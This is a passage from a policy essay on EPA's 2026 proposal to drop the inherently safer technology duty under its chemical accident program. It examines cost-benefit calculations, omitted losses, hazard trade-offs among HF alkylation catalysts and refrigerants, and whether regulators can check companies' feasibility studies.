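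An outside search has its own problems. The people who know most about a new catalyst may be its sellers. A company may also have good reason not to show a confidential process to consultants who also work for its competitors. So a technology options analysis can lengthen the list of options, but someone still has to judge which ones would work at a particular plant.

### The case for leaving the decision to the operator

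In its 2026 proposal, EPA says that owners and operators are best placed to judge whether a safer option is feasible, because hazards vary from site to site. This argument is serious because the same substitution can be a good idea at one plant and a bad one at another, depending on how the units connect, how far away the neighbors live, what the roads are like and what the staff know how to run. Much of this knowledge never appears in a document a regulator could read.

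A regulator looking from outside could miss the drawbacks of replacing a toxic refrigerant such as ammonia. New Jersey's food plants told the state's Department of Environmental Protection that hydrofluorocarbons and similar refrigerants contribute to global warming or damage the ozone layer, and that carbon dioxide systems run at higher pressures and could suffocate workers. Ordering every plant to remove its ammonia might therefore exchange one danger for another. Contra Costa Health also warns that a chemical can be safer in one respect and worse in another, and it leaves the facility to determine the impact of a release.

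Another argument for letting the operator decide is that it has to run the plant safely every day. If a regulator orders a conversion and the new process fails, each can blame the other. Operators also have their own reasons to avoid accidents, which can kill their employees, destroy their equipment and expose them to lawsuits. A regulator may demand too much because it does not pay for the conversion, or too little because the plant is a large local employer.

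These arguments show only that operators know their plants better than anyone else. Ashford's point was that they often do not know the alternatives better. Knowing the plant also does not make an operator neutral. A company that converts its HF unit pays the whole bill, while much of the benefit goes to people living nearby, who would otherwise face a small chance of a catastrophe. Liability gives the company some reason to count that benefit, but a very large accident could cost more than the company is worth. Even a perfectly informed and honest company could therefore conclude that a conversion is not worth its money when it would be worth it for the town and the company together.

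A rule can use the operator's knowledge without letting the operator make the final decision. Contra Costa, for example, has the company write the analysis and then defend it. EPA's argument is a strong reason to have the company do the study and a fairly strong reason for a regulator to be cautious about overruling it, but a much weaker reason to make the company's answer final. The case for making it final would be stronger if outsiders could never tell whether a company's reasons were good, but then EPA would also have trouble with its own plan to seek safer technology through enforcement at individual sites.

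A company's reasons for rejecting a safer option often reflect both its knowledge and its interest. The food plants rejected carbon dioxide partly because of the new hazards, which take expertise to assess, and partly because they would have had to pay the substantial cost of replacing an entire refrigeration system. The state's summary does not show how much each reason counted, so a reader cannot tell whether the plants would have made the change if it had been cheaper.

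## How does the counting of costs settle the answer?

A company that rejects a safer option on cost has to compare its price with something, usually the harm the option would prevent. The result depends on which harms the company counts, how many years it looks ahead and whether it includes other people's losses. Regulators face the same choices when they decide whether to have a rule. EPA published its calculations when it proposed to drop the federal adoption duty, so anyone can check how much those choices affect the result.

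### EPA's break-even calculation

In its proposal, EPA (2026) used a break-even calculation, which finds how much harm a rule must prevent to cover its cost. Agencies use this method when they can estimate a rule's costs but not its benefits.

EPA put the cost of adopting safeguards at $168.7 million a year. Accidents at the plants subject to the duty cost an average of $277.57 million a year between 2014 and 2023, so the duty would have to prevent about 61 percent of these losses to pay for itself. Including the required studies raises the cost to $208.9 million a year, or about 75 percent of the losses. EPA said it knew of no data suggesting that the safeguards would cut losses even by half.

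Two years earlier, EPA made a similar calculation and reached the opposite conclusion. Its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* for the final 2024 rule compared the cost of the whole rule, $257 million a year, with losses of $540 million a year at all plants in the program. The rule would have had to prevent about 48 percent of those losses to cover its cost, and EPA judged that cost reasonable. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Risk Management Programs* (2026) cites the $540 million figure against the new proposal, along with EPA's finding that at least 70 plants had more than one reportable accident between 2016 and 2020.

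The 2026 comparison is fairer in one respect, because a duty that binds 662 plants cannot prevent accidents at the other eleven thousand or so. But neither percentage is an estimate of what the rule would achieve. EPA admitted in 2024 that it had no data on how much any provision would reduce accidents, and it still had none in 2026. It resolved that uncertainty in the rule's favor the first time but not the second.

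### The missing losses

EPA acknowledges in a footnote to the 2026 proposal that its accident costs omit some damage. According to the 2024 analysis, the main omissions are lost production, emergency response, lawsuits, long-term illness, environmental damage, lower house prices and much of the cost of evacuations.

Some of these uncounted losses may be larger than the ones EPA counted. Plants report damaged property to the agency but not the output they lose while they rebuild. Using insurance data from the consultancy Marsh, EPA concluded in 2024 that lost production typically costs two or three times as much as the property damage. That multiplier is uncertain. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* for the 2022 draft gave a range from zero to four or five times the property damage.

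House prices are another example. EPA's 2024 analysis describes a study by Guignet and colleagues, who examined home sales near accident sites across the country. Accidents with effects beyond the fence lowered the value of homes within 5.75 kilometers by 2 to 3 percent, and prices stayed lower for about a decade. The researchers put the total loss at $39.5 billion around 661 facilities, or about $60 million per facility. (These facilities come from the whole program and are not the 662 plants under the adoption duty.)

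The most serious omission is the kind of disaster so rare that none happened in the years EPA examined. In 1989 an explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers and caused $1.8 billion in property damage in 2022 dollars. The accident records behind the 2024 analysis contain nothing of that size, let alone anything like the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people and led Congress to create the program.

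Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that one of the 662 plants has a disaster costing $10 billion. Ten years of records would contain no such disaster about 90 percent of the time. But the risk would add an average of $100 million to yearly losses, bringing them to $377.57 million. The adoption duty would then have to prevent about 45 percent of losses instead of 60 percent.

The table adds each of these losses separately to EPA's figure.

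| Losses counted | Yearly total | Share the duty must prevent | Share with studies included |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA's recorded losses | $278 million | 61% | 75% |
| Plus a $10 billion disaster with a 1% yearly chance | $378 million | 45% | 55% |
| Plus lost production at twice the property damage | about $745 million | 23% | 28% |
| Plus lower house prices | about $820 million | 21% | 25% |

The last two rows are rough estimates. For lost production, I assumed that on-site property damage makes up the same share of losses at these plants as in the whole program, about 84 percent. For house prices, I multiplied $60 million by the roughly nine accidents a year at these plants with off-site effects. The added losses also overlap, since a fall in house prices partly reflects the fear of another accident.

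Every row assumes that the duty would prevent the same share of the added losses as of the recorded ones. If the safeguards did nothing to prevent the disaster, the 60 percent figure would not change. But in 2024 EPA expected the rule to do the most to reduce the highest-impact accidents. Even so, rare disasters alone do not justify the rule's cost. If the rule prevented only 10 percent of losses, a $10 billion disaster would have to occur about every seven years for it to break even, and the American record does not suggest a rate close to that.

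The recorded losses are also unstable. In EPA's 2022 analysis, the median accident with any measured damage cost $50,000. The largest, a 2019 explosion at a TPC Group plant in Port Neches, Texas, that EPA says forced 50,000 people to evacuate, cost $615.5 million, about a quarter of all the losses measured over five years. EPA also raised its estimate for 2004 to 2013 from $275 million a year in the 2022 analysis to $473 million in the 2024 one, far more than inflation would explain. A single bad year or a new method of valuing damage could change the 60 percent figure substantially.

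### What EPA priced

The $168.7 million is mostly the cost of add-on safeguards. EPA estimated it by averaging the prices of 30 ways of reducing risk. The average was about $4.4 million for a refinery and $550,000 for a chemical plant. EPA assumed each plant would adopt one measure every five years. It excluded the most expensive changes, such as replacing HF units, because a plant could always comply by doing something cheaper.

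The 60 percent figure therefore cannot show whether substitution is worth its cost. In its 2026 proposal, EPA nevertheless follows the calculation by arguing that companies can achieve high levels of protection without "costly safer technologies," although it had left the cost of those technologies out of the calculation.

The agency also ignored any savings or extra revenue from the new measures, which would lower the rule's estimated cost, and the production that plants would lose while installing them, which would raise it.

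A company faces the same problem when it compares the price of converting a single plant with the cost of keeping the old process. A less dangerous process may use cheaper inputs, run more efficiently, shut down less often, and need fewer detectors and less emergency equipment. A company that counts only the construction bill will reject some conversions that would have paid for themselves. Sometimes keeping the old process is cheaper over the plant's lifetime because the new one costs more to run.

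The time horizon matters for the same reason. EPA's analysis covers ten years, but much of the equipment would last longer. At EPA's prices, an average refinery measure costs $4.4 million to build and about $180,000 a year to run. With the construction cost spread over ten years, the measure costs about $620,000 per year of protection. Over thirty years, it costs about $330,000 per year. Neither figure includes discounting, which gives less weight to money spent or saved later.

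A short horizon is especially unfavorable to a rule that plants comply with gradually. EPA counted the full construction cost of a safeguard built in the tenth year but would have counted at most one year of its benefits. The agency conceded in 2024 that over a longer period the rule might break even if it prevented fewer accidents each year.

### Who pays and who benefits

Most of the losses that EPA can measure fall on the plants. For 2016 to 2020, EPA put losses at $434 million a year onsite and $43 million a year offsite. Nearly all of the onsite losses were damage to the plants' own property, and about $28 million a year came from deaths and injuries.

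These figures support EPA's current position more than the agency seems to have noticed. If a company bears about 90 percent of the losses, a mandate mainly forces it to protect its own equipment. The company already has a strong reason to buy any safeguard that would pay for itself, so it is unclear why the government would need to require one.

The outside figure is small because it omits the losses that would justify a mandate. It includes no deaths, since no member of the public died in a reportable accident in those five years. It also omits the fall in house prices and the cost to customers. EPA's analyses cite an estimate from the research organization RAND that a 2015 accident at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, cost the state's drivers more than $2.4 billion in higher gasoline prices. Some of that money went to other refineries as extra revenue, so not all of it was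 a loss to society.

A company also has less reason to choose a safer process because it can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $2 billion runs a plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster. The expected loss is $10 million a year, but the company's share is at most $2 million. If an alternative process removed the danger for $5 million a year, the company would save money by rejecting it, even though the alternative would prevent expected losses of twice its cost.

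### New plants and existing ones

The same safer process can be cheap in a new plant and very expensive in an existing one. Suppose a unit costs $300 million to build with a dangerous process and $330 million with a less dangerous one. Before construction, the less dangerous process costs an extra $30 million. Once the company has built the dangerous unit, it cannot get the $300 million back, so switching costs the full $330 million plus the production lost during the conversion. The company would then pay at least eleven times as much for the same yearly benefit.

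The best argument for EPA's proposal to limit the study to new processes is that the early phases of design offer the best opportunity to consider inherently safer technology. EPA cites a 2012 report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, for this view. Studying new processes would cost about $8.8 million a year, compared with $18.5 million for the initial evaluations required in 2024. EPA would also collect data it now lacks on why companies reject safer designs, including cost and technical infeasibility.

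However, EPA also says that many safer options may still be practicable after the design phase. A rule that covers only new processes leaves existing hazards in place until the old units close, and refineries can run a unit for decades. It might also give companies a small extra reason to repair old units instead of replacing them. A regulator could instead require a new study when a company plans a major rebuild, since the company will already be paying for construction and lost production.

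### Methyl isocyanate in Institute, West Virginia

The National Research Council's report, *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience*, concerns an existing plant in Institute, West Virginia, where safer options came up repeatedly. MIC is the chemical that leaked at Bhopal, from a plant run by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary. Union Carbide also built the Institute plant, which later passed to Bayer CropScience. Bayer made MIC there and stored it for use in several pesticides.

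In August 2008, a runaway reaction in one of the pesticide units caused an explosion that killed two workers. The explosion did not breach a nearby tank of MIC. Bayer announced a year later it would cut its MIC storage by 80 percent, and Congress had the Chemical Safety Board commission the council's study.

The panel compared the existing process with three kinds of change. Bayer could make the pesticides with chemistry that did not need MIC. It could make MIC in a process that used it up immediately, so the plant would not have to store any. Or it could rearrange the equipment to store less MIC and move it shorter distances. All three had drawbacks. For example, the MIC-free route to the pesticide carbaryl still uses phosgene, which is also highly toxic.

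Bayer and the plant's earlier owners had considered alternatives over the years but kept making and storing MIC. The panel mainly criticized them for never doing a systematic and complete assessment of inherently safer processes for MIC or the pesticides made from it. How far their hazard reviews covered such options depended on what each team's members happened to know. A complete assessment might have led to the same decision, given the alternatives' drawbacks, but it would have shown what the owners were giving up and why.

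Bayer stopped making MIC for other reasons. In 2010 it agreed with EPA to phase out aldicarb, one of the main pesticides it made with MIC, and in January 2011 it said it would end MIC production by mid-2012. It still planned to restart the rebuilt unit and run it until then, but residents sued and a federal judge temporarily blocked the restart. Bayer abandoned the restart in March 2011 because the delay meant missing that year's growing season.

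The hazard disappeared once the product had little future and restarting production was no longer worthwhile. Safer processes had not become cheaper. While the pesticides were selling well, the company had to weigh the cost of any alternative against keeping a profitable unit with years of production ahead of it.

### Gross disproportion

British safety law treats cost differently. Employers must reduce risk to a level as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means adding protection until the cost of more would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 court case about a mine. Under ALARP, a company must adopt a measure that costs slightly more than it saves, even though an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would let the company reject it.

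The law does not define "grossly." At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, British regulators suggested that costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers. For risks to the public, they suggested a factor of two where the risk was low and ten where it was high.

The invented refinery from earlier could convert its HF unit for $200 million. If the conversion would eliminate a 1 in 2,000 yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster, and the unit has 25 years left to run, the expected benefit is $5 million a year, or $125 million in total without discounting. The conversion costs 1.6 times that amount, so the company could reject it under an ordinary analysis. If the rule instead required conversion unless the cost exceeded three times the benefit, or $375 million, the company would have to go ahead.

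If EPA's calculation used a factor of three, the adoption duty would have to prevent about 20 percent of recorded losses instead of 60. This only illustrates the size of the difference, because ALARP normally applies to measures at a particular site. ALARP also differs from the test in Contra Costa's guidance, which compares the cost with what the unit can bear, regardless of how much safety the money would buy.

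But ALARP still leaves the company in control of most of the numbers. If the refinery's analysts put the chance of disaster at 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 2,000, the expected benefit falls to $12.5 million. The conversion then costs sixteen times its benefit, so the company can reject it even under a factor of ten. No accident record is long enough to show which estimate is right. If the company keeps the 1 in 2,000 estimate but says it will close the unit in ten years, the benefit falls to $50 million, and it can reject the conversion under a factor of three.

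The standard also concerns risk, whereas inherently safer technology is supposed to reduce the hazard. Once a company has installed enough barriers and detectors to make a release very unlikely, removing the chemical adds little benefit, and the conversion may look grossly disproportionate. A company that adds safeguards first can therefore make substitution harder to justify later.

### Could the money buy more safety elsewhere?

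Defenders of add-on safeguards would say that this is how it should be, because spending $200 million to remove the remaining risk is wasteful if safeguards have already made an accident very unlikely. EPA similarly argues that several layers of prevention may protect people as well as, or better than, some inherently safer technologies. It also warns, as New Jersey's food plants did, that a redesign can create new hazards.

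The argument can be right. Suppose a company owns ten similar units, each with expected accident losses of $10 million a year. It could spend $200 million to convert one unit and eliminate its losses, saving $10 million a year. Or it could spend the same amount on safeguards for all ten, at $20 million each, and cut losses by 80 percent, saving $80 million a year. The safeguards would be better even for the neighbors as a group.

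But this argument holds only if the company actually spends the money on safeguards. A company that rejects a $200 million conversion as a poor use of money doesn't have to spend anything on a better option. The 2024 rule partly dealt with this problem by requiring companies to adopt some safeguard, but EPA now proposes to remove that requirement.

The 80 percent also depends on the safeguards working when they are needed. If three safeguards each have a 1 in 10 chance of failing and their failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail together is 1 in 1,000. If there is also a 1 in 100 chance that a shared problem, such as a power cut or a neglected maintenance budget, disables all three at once, the chance of total failure rises to about 1 in 90. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely reduce it.

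The Bhopal plant had several layers of protection on paper, but when the MIC escaped, the refrigeration system that should have kept it cool was off, the scrubber that should have neutralized the gas was on standby, and the flare that should have burned it was out of service. A smaller stock of MIC would have limited the leak whatever state the equipment was in. EPA claims that safeguards at American plants can match inherently safer technology, but it cites no data on how often those safeguards fail together. Its claim therefore has no more evidence behind it than the benefits it refuses to credit to the 2024 rule.

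## Safer than what, and for which danger?

A refinery that weighs the price of replacing its HF against the harm avoided has assumed that the replacement is safer. That may well be true, but the answer can depend on which danger the company considers, which people it counts and how far beyond the plant it looks.

### What the comparison needs

The idea of inherent safety goes back to Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer who asked, after an explosion at Flixborough in England in 1974, why plants kept such large quantities of dangerous material. By 2010, Congress had considered several proposals to write the idea into law, but it had no agreed definition. The US Department of Homeland Security, which worried that terrorists might release toxic chemicals, commissioned a definition from a branch of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers.

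The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Definition for Inherently Safer Technology in Production, Transportation, Storage, and Use* (2010) concludes that a technology "can only be described as inherently safer when compared to a different technology." Anyone who makes the claim must also specify the hazards, their location and the people who might be affected.

A claim that one option is inherently safer needs a specific alternative for comparison, a named hazard and a boundary, such as the plant's fence, the delivery route or the whole supply chain. It also needs a measure of how much safer the option is.

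The department had also asked for a definition that would let people measure the safety of alternatives and select the safest process. The Center replied that experts had no agreed way to do this. A chemical-security blogger predicted in *IST Definition* (2010) that neither side of the political debate would be able to use the result to justify its position.

Whether a technology counts as safer can depend on what it is compared with. Two refineries in the Los Angeles area use HF mixed with an additive that makes it less volatile. The mixture is inherently safer than pure HF but less safe than a solid catalyst, which cannot form a cloud. Even the advantage over pure HF may be small. In their *Petition to Prohibit the Use of Hydrogen Fluoride in Domestic Oil Refining* (2025), Clean Air Council, Communities for a Better Environment and NRDC say they believe that the additive makes up less than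 a tenth of the mixture at the Torrance refinery, though the owner has apparently not published the formula. The three environmental groups asked EPA to ban HF from refineries, with or without the additive.

Which option is safer can also depend on who is at risk. The Center for Chemical Process Safety gives the example of a plant that can receive a toxic gas in ten 1-ton cylinders or one 10-ton truck. People who live several miles away are safer with the cylinders, because a single leak can release only a tenth as much gas. The plant's operators are safer with the truck, because they connect and disconnect one container instead of ten. Suppose the plant uses 1,000 tons a year and each connection has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a leak that injures a worker. The plant would expect one injury every ten years with cylinders and one every hundred years with trucks. Engineers can calculate the risks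 to both groups, but someone still has to judge how much safety the workers should give up for the neighbors.

Whether a change is safer also depends on where the boundary is drawn. In a checklist for designers, the Center for Chemical Process Safety (2019) lists just-in-time deliveries as a way to cut the stock of a hazardous material. A plant that replaces one 20-ton delivery a week with four 5-ton deliveries needs to hold much less at any moment, which makes the plant inherently safer. But the same tonnage then travels the same distance in four times as many trucks, so crashes become more frequent, though each can release less. The checklist also includes making the material on site from something less hazardous, as a few New Jersey plants did, which can reduce the hazard both on the road and in the plant.

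### Ammonia, carbon dioxide and fluorocarbons

New Jersey's food plants could choose among three refrigerants. Ammonia is the worst of the three if the hazard is toxicity, and it can drift beyond the plant and harm people outside. Clean Air Council, Communities for a Better Environment and NRDC cite a 2023 ammonia release from a truck that killed three adults and two children.

Ammonia is safer than carbon dioxide if the named hazard is pressure, because carbon dioxide needs much higher pressures to do the same job. Carbon dioxide is also odorless and can suffocate people in a closed room, whereas the smell of ammonia usually warns people early. Most of the danger from carbon dioxide therefore falls on workers indoors. A plant next to a school has a stronger reason to switch from ammonia than an isolated plant with many people working in its cold rooms.

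Hydrofluorocarbons avoid most of these dangers but warm the climate. One common blend, R-404A, causes nearly 4,000 times as much warming over a century as the same weight of carbon dioxide. A plant that leaks 100 kilograms of it a year adds about as much warming as 390 metric tons of carbon dioxide. Unlike the harm from a toxic release, this warming results from ordinary leakage, without an accident, and affects the whole world.

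A rule about sudden toxic releases would favor hydrofluorocarbons over ammonia, while a climate rule would favor ammonia. New Jersey's rule is about toxic releases, but its feasibility factors include the environment, so the food plants could cite global warming as a reason to keep their ammonia. Companies can thus refuse a change by citing hazards that lawmakers left out of the comparison.

A plant can also combine refrigerants, using ammonia in the machine room and carbon dioxide in the pipes through the cold stores. This reduces the amount of ammonia and keeps it away from most of the staff, but the plant has to manage both a toxic refrigerant and a high-pressure one. Whether the combination is inherently safer than ammonia alone again depends on the hazard.

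### Four catalysts for the same job

The choice in alkylation is less evenly balanced.

| Catalyst | What happens if it escapes | Position in US refineries |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | It boils at about 67°F, so on a warm day it can form a dense toxic cloud close to the ground | About 43 refineries use it |
| Sulfuric acid | It boils above 500°F and mostly stays liquid, so a low wall can contain it, but it burns skin | The most established alternative |
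| Ionic liquid | It stays liquid at ordinary temperatures and has relatively low toxicity | Chevron converted its Salt Lake City unit in 2021 |
| Solid acid | It does not evaporate, and workers need little protective equipment | The owner of a refinery in Wynnewood, Oklahoma, announced a conversion in 2023 |

The descriptions come from the petition by Clean Air Council, Communities for a Better Environment and NRDC, which want HF banned. Some of the evidence for the newer catalysts also comes from companies that sell them. Honeywell, which markets the ionic liquid technology with Chevron, has called it safer for people than HF. But Honeywell is also the only American maker of HF for refineries, so it has a commercial interest in both.

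If the hazard is a toxic cloud that reaches the town, HF is clearly the worst of the four. The Torrance refinery's owner has estimated that a release could spread 6.2 miles, and about 840,000 people live within that distance. One release could not harm all of them, because the cloud would travel downwind and not in every direction. But a sulfuric acid spill would normally threaten only people close to it.

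Sulfuric acid compares less well with HF once transport is counted. A sulfuric acid unit uses up far more catalyst than an HF unit, roughly a hundred times as much per barrel of product by a common rule of thumb. Most refineries send the spent acid to another plant for regeneration and bring fresh acid back. Replacing HF with sulfuric acid could therefore put many more trucks or rail cars in transit and cause more crashes, though the acid spilled in a crash would mostly stay on the ground. The regeneration plant also has to handle toxic sulfur gases, so some of the danger may move to the people who live near it.

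But the wider boundary also adds to the risks of HF. Only one American plant, in Louisiana, makes it for refineries, and deliveries can travel more than a thousand miles. The groups modeled a truck crash at a highway interchange in Phoenix, a city that deliveries to Los Angeles probably pass through. They found that HF could reach potentially lethal levels in an area where more than 41,000 people live. A company that studies only its own site misses both this danger and the danger from the extra sulfuric acid trucks.

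### What the HF accident record measures

HF refineries look dangerous or fairly safe depending on whether accidents are counted per facility or per process. According to EPA, refineries with HF alkylation had 1.42 reportable accidents each between 2014 and 2023. All facilities with HF processes averaged about 0.32 HF accidents each over the same ten years, so the refineries look more than four times as bad. But a refinery has many regulated processes. Per process, the refineries had 0.09 accidents in the decade, compared with about 0.24 for HF processes in general, which makes the refineries look less than half as bad.

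The comparison is also rough because the two groups of figures seem to cover different accidents. The 43 refineries averaged 1.42 accidents each, or about 61 in total, but EPA's count by chemical includes only about 45 HF accidents at all types of facilities. At least 16 of the refineries' accidents must have involved something else. Replacing HF would not have prevented those, and the refineries' record partly reflects the general dangers of refining.

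The refiners' trade association, AFPM (2022), argued that the data show companies manage HF alkylation well. An industry commenter cited in EPA's *Response to Comments* on the 2024 rule counted 46 reportable HF releases at petroleum facilities between 2004 and 2020. More than 60 percent of them involved one pound or less. The commenter added that the four incidents between 2016 and 2020 caused no deaths, injuries or evacuations outside the plants.

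EPA replied that its main concern was recent fires and explosions that could have triggered a large release. In Torrance in 2015, debris from an explosion landed near the HF tanks. In Philadelphia in 2019, an explosion threw a 19-ton piece of equipment more than 2,000 feet. The commenter measured how much HF had escaped, while EPA was concerned with how much could have. When the worst accident is very rare, EPA's approach is more informative, but it is also easier to dispute because someone has to judge how close a near miss came to a large release.

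### The price also depends on the comparator

EPA's estimate of $50 million to $900 million for converting an HF unit covers both modifying the unit and replacing it. An industry commenter estimated that replacing all of the country's HF alkylation capacity with new sulfuric acid units would cost $15 billion to $45 billion, an average of about $330 million to $1 billion for each of the 45 facilities EPA counted at the time. A company that considers only a new sulfuric acid unit may therefore decide it can't afford to switch, without learning what it would cost to do what Chevron did and convert its existing unit to an ionic liquid.

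None of these prices affects which catalyst is safer. The groups filed their petition under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which requires EPA to ignore cost when it decides whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable. EPA weighs cost only when it decides what to do about the risk. A study of safer options could likewise rank the catalysts by safety before anyone prices them. Readers could then see whether a company rejected an option because it was no safer or because it was expensive.

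### How the weights choose the winner

One way to handle several hazards is to score each one and add up the scores. In 1999, the Finnish engineer Anna-Mari Heikkilä published such a method, the Inherent Safety Index. It combines a dozen subscores for the chemicals and the process, including toxicity, flammability, inventory, temperature and pressure. The total can reach 53, and a lower total means an inherently safer process.

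Ammonia and carbon dioxide, the two natural refrigerants, each score 4 points on Heikkilä's toxicity and pressure subscores combined. The toxicity score depends on the concentration that workers may breathe over a working day. Ammonia's limit of about 25 parts per million gives it a 3, and carbon dioxide's limit of 5,000 gives it a 1. An ammonia system that runs at about 15 times atmospheric pressure scores 1 for pressure, while a carbon dioxide system that runs at about 100 times scores 3.

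The tie depends on Heikkilä's choice of scales. The index adds the scores without explicit weights, but toxicity can earn up to 6 points, pressure up to 4 and corrosiveness only 2, so some hazards affect the total more than others. The Center for Chemical Process Safety pointed out that any single number for inherent safety must weight different harms. There is no technical way to establish how many points of fire risk equal one point of poisoning.

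The weights can easily decide the result. In an invented example, option A scores 8 for toxicity and 2 for pressure, while option B scores 3 for toxicity and 6 for pressure.

| Option | Toxicity | Pressure | Total at equal weights | Total if pressure counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 9 | 15 |

Option B wins by one point at equal weights, but option A wins by three if pressure counts double. The two tie when pressure counts 1.25 times as much as toxicity. A weight of 1.2 therefore favors B and a weight of 1.3 favors A, and an engineer could hardly prove which weight is right. A company that can set the weights after seeing the scores can usually find a respectable reason to prefer the process it already has.

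The Center suggested ranking the options separately for each hazard and then using formal decision methods to choose among them. Separate rankings make the trade-off visible, though someone still has to make it. They also show when there is no trade-off. For example, if option C scored 2 for toxicity and 1 for pressure, it would beat both A and B however the two hazards were weighted.

### Can different accident causes give contradictory answers?

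In its 2026 proposal, EPA cited the fact that "safer" depends on the danger being considered as a reason to drop the practicability assessment. A team might study the same process for equipment failure, a natural disaster, human error or sabotage. EPA argued that these studies would often give different and perhaps contradictory answers, so companies would not know what counts as practicable. A change that reduces one risk might also increase another.

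The agency gave no example, but the choice between cylinders and a truck could be one. The team should choose the truck if it worries about mistakes in connecting containers, and the cylinders if it worries about an earthquake or a bomb that ruptures a container. EPA is right that a team could reach both conclusions about the same plant.

The problem is much smaller when an option removes the hazard. An earthquake, a worn pipe or a saboteur cannot release a cloud of HF from a refinery that has none. Engineers prefer to remove a hazard partly because they cannot foresee every way an accident might start. The team still has to study any hazards the replacement brings, but it does not have to assess the risk from HF separately for every possible cause.

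Add-on safeguards depend more on the cause of an accident than inherently safer options do. Water sprays may work well against a small leak from a valve but fail in an explosion that damages their pumps or controls. The groups that petitioned EPA report that systems meant to limit HF releases failed in Texas City in 1987, in Corpus Christi in 2009 and in Philadelphia in 2019. If contradictory answers were a reason not to assess inherently safer options, they would be a stronger reason to doubt the layers of safeguards that EPA prefers.

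EPA also does not apply its objection consistently. It would keep the evaluation for new processes, and it asked for comments on requiring the practicability assessment for them too. It expected this to add no burden because designers probably do such assessments already. But designers of a new plant must also allow for human error, natural disasters and sabotage. If they can resolve the contradictions, then the contradictions do not make it impossible to assess an existing plant. EPA's better argument is that existing plants are more expensive to change. In comments published by the California Attorney General, a group of states and cities asked EPA to keep all of the 2024 duties for existing processes.

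### Does relative mean impossible to regulate?

Industry groups made a broader version of this argument before EPA did. One commenter on the 2022 draft called inherent safety a "relative concept" that depends on the hazard and the plant's current technology and concluded that it had little practical use in a hazard review. The commenter added that no technology is free of risk, so a duty to study alternatives would encourage companies to shift risk, which means reducing one danger by creating another or by moving the danger to other people.

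EPA replied by defending its order of preference, which puts removing a hazard ahead of guarding against it. That is a reason for a company to favor an inherently safer option once it has found one, but not a way to decide which option qualifies.

Inherent safety is relative, as the commenter said and the Center's experts agreed, but regulators routinely deal with relative qualities. A car's fuel economy, for example, depends on the driver, the road and the load, so regulators test every car on the same simulated trip. The result will be wrong for many drivers, but it still allows a fair comparison of two cars.

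A rule could treat alkylation the same way by settling the terms of the comparison in advance:

- The hazard is a toxic cloud that could kill people outside the refinery.
- The comparators are all catalysts that refineries already use commercially.
- The boundary includes the refinery and the routes by which its catalyst arrives and leaves.
- The measure is the number of people within reach of the largest plausible release.

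Parts of this already exist. EPA said in 2024 that companies don't need to invent new processes and should focus on known substitutes that have proved safe in commercial use. Refineries estimate how far a worst-case release would spread and how many people live within that distance, although their reports to EPA leave out transport. The federal program's threshold quantities also work as a crude fixed standard, because they give a plant some reason to hold less of a chemical.

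Under these terms, a company could not avoid the question by pointing out that sulfuric acid burns skin or that ionic liquids have a shorter track record. It could still raise both points when explaining whether a change is feasible. The ranking would be fairly clear, even without an index.

Some cases would be easier still, because the same change makes both workers and neighbors safer and nobody has to weigh one group against the other. If a plant removes a tank of toxic chemical it no longer needs, it has less to leak and less to maintain. The Center's example is a feed tank that holds exactly the amount of raw material a reaction needs, so nobody can add too much and start a runaway reaction.

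Changing a process can shift risk to other people, so a comparison of the old and new processes should include risks outside the plant. Keeping the old process also puts particular people at risk, including those who live along the HF delivery routes. A study that weighs the new dangers of a change against only the familiar dangers inside the fence will tend to favor the existing plant.

### What a fixed comparison would miss

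Any fixed list of hazards leaves something out. A rule that named only toxic clouds would push food plants toward hydrofluorocarbons, because it would not count the warming they cause. A rule that listed more hazards would need to assign them weights. Without weights, it would give a clear answer only when one option was better on every hazard. Leaving out the weights is more honest. The rule would still settle many easy cases, and someone would have to make and explain a judgment in the hard ones.

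A fixed boundary has similar gaps. One industry commenter warned that some refineries might close their HF units instead of converting them, and that the country would then import more of the gasoline ingredient those units make. If the foreign supplier also used HF, the rule would move the danger abroad. A national regulator might reasonably count only people in its own country, but it should not then claim to have reduced the danger everywhere.

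The list of comparators would also go out of date. Chevron and Honeywell started their first commercial ionic liquid unit in 2021, so a 2015 list would have omitted it. The five-year hazard reviews would be a natural time to update the list, provided that someone other than the individual companies is responsible for it.

Companies may also design plants to score well on the measure, as carmakers did with fuel tests. A company could split a plant's stock among several small tanks to make the largest single release look smaller, even though one fire could reach them all. Local conditions can also make the standard ranking wrong. A refinery next to a sulfuric acid plant might need no trucks, while another might have to send every load through a crowded town. A rule could handle such cases by letting a company depart from the standard ranking if it repeated the comparison with its own figures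 for the same hazard, boundary and measure. The regulator would then need enough information to check those figures.

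## Could the regulator test the study, or only confirm that it existed?

An inspector can confirm in an afternoon that a refinery has studied its alternatives by checking that the report is on file, lists the team and the options, and is dated within the last five years. Judging whether the refinery was right to reject an option takes much longer and requires people and information that regulators often lack.

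### What it takes to challenge a finding

Take the invented refinery again, and suppose it has concluded that converting its HF unit to sulfuric acid would cost $200 million and is not practicable. To challenge that conclusion, a regulator needs five things:

- Process engineers, who can judge whether the refinery could reuse its existing vessels and cooling equipment. Much of the price may depend on the answer.
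- Cost data from real conversions. EPA's published range of $50 million to $900 million is so wide that it would contradict almost no estimate.
- Knowledge of other plants. If a similar refinery has switched, the regulator can ask what makes this one different.
- Time on site, to compare the report with the equipment and talk to the people who run it.
- The power to reject the finding. Without it, an engineer who proves the refinery wrong can only ask it to think again.

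### EPA's inspectors

Most states never took over the federal program, so EPA has to oversee most of the plants itself. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed in EPA Training and Oversight for Risk Management Program Inspections* (2013) counted 45 inspectors nationwide and 11,057 plants under EPA's direct oversight, or about 246 plants per inspector.

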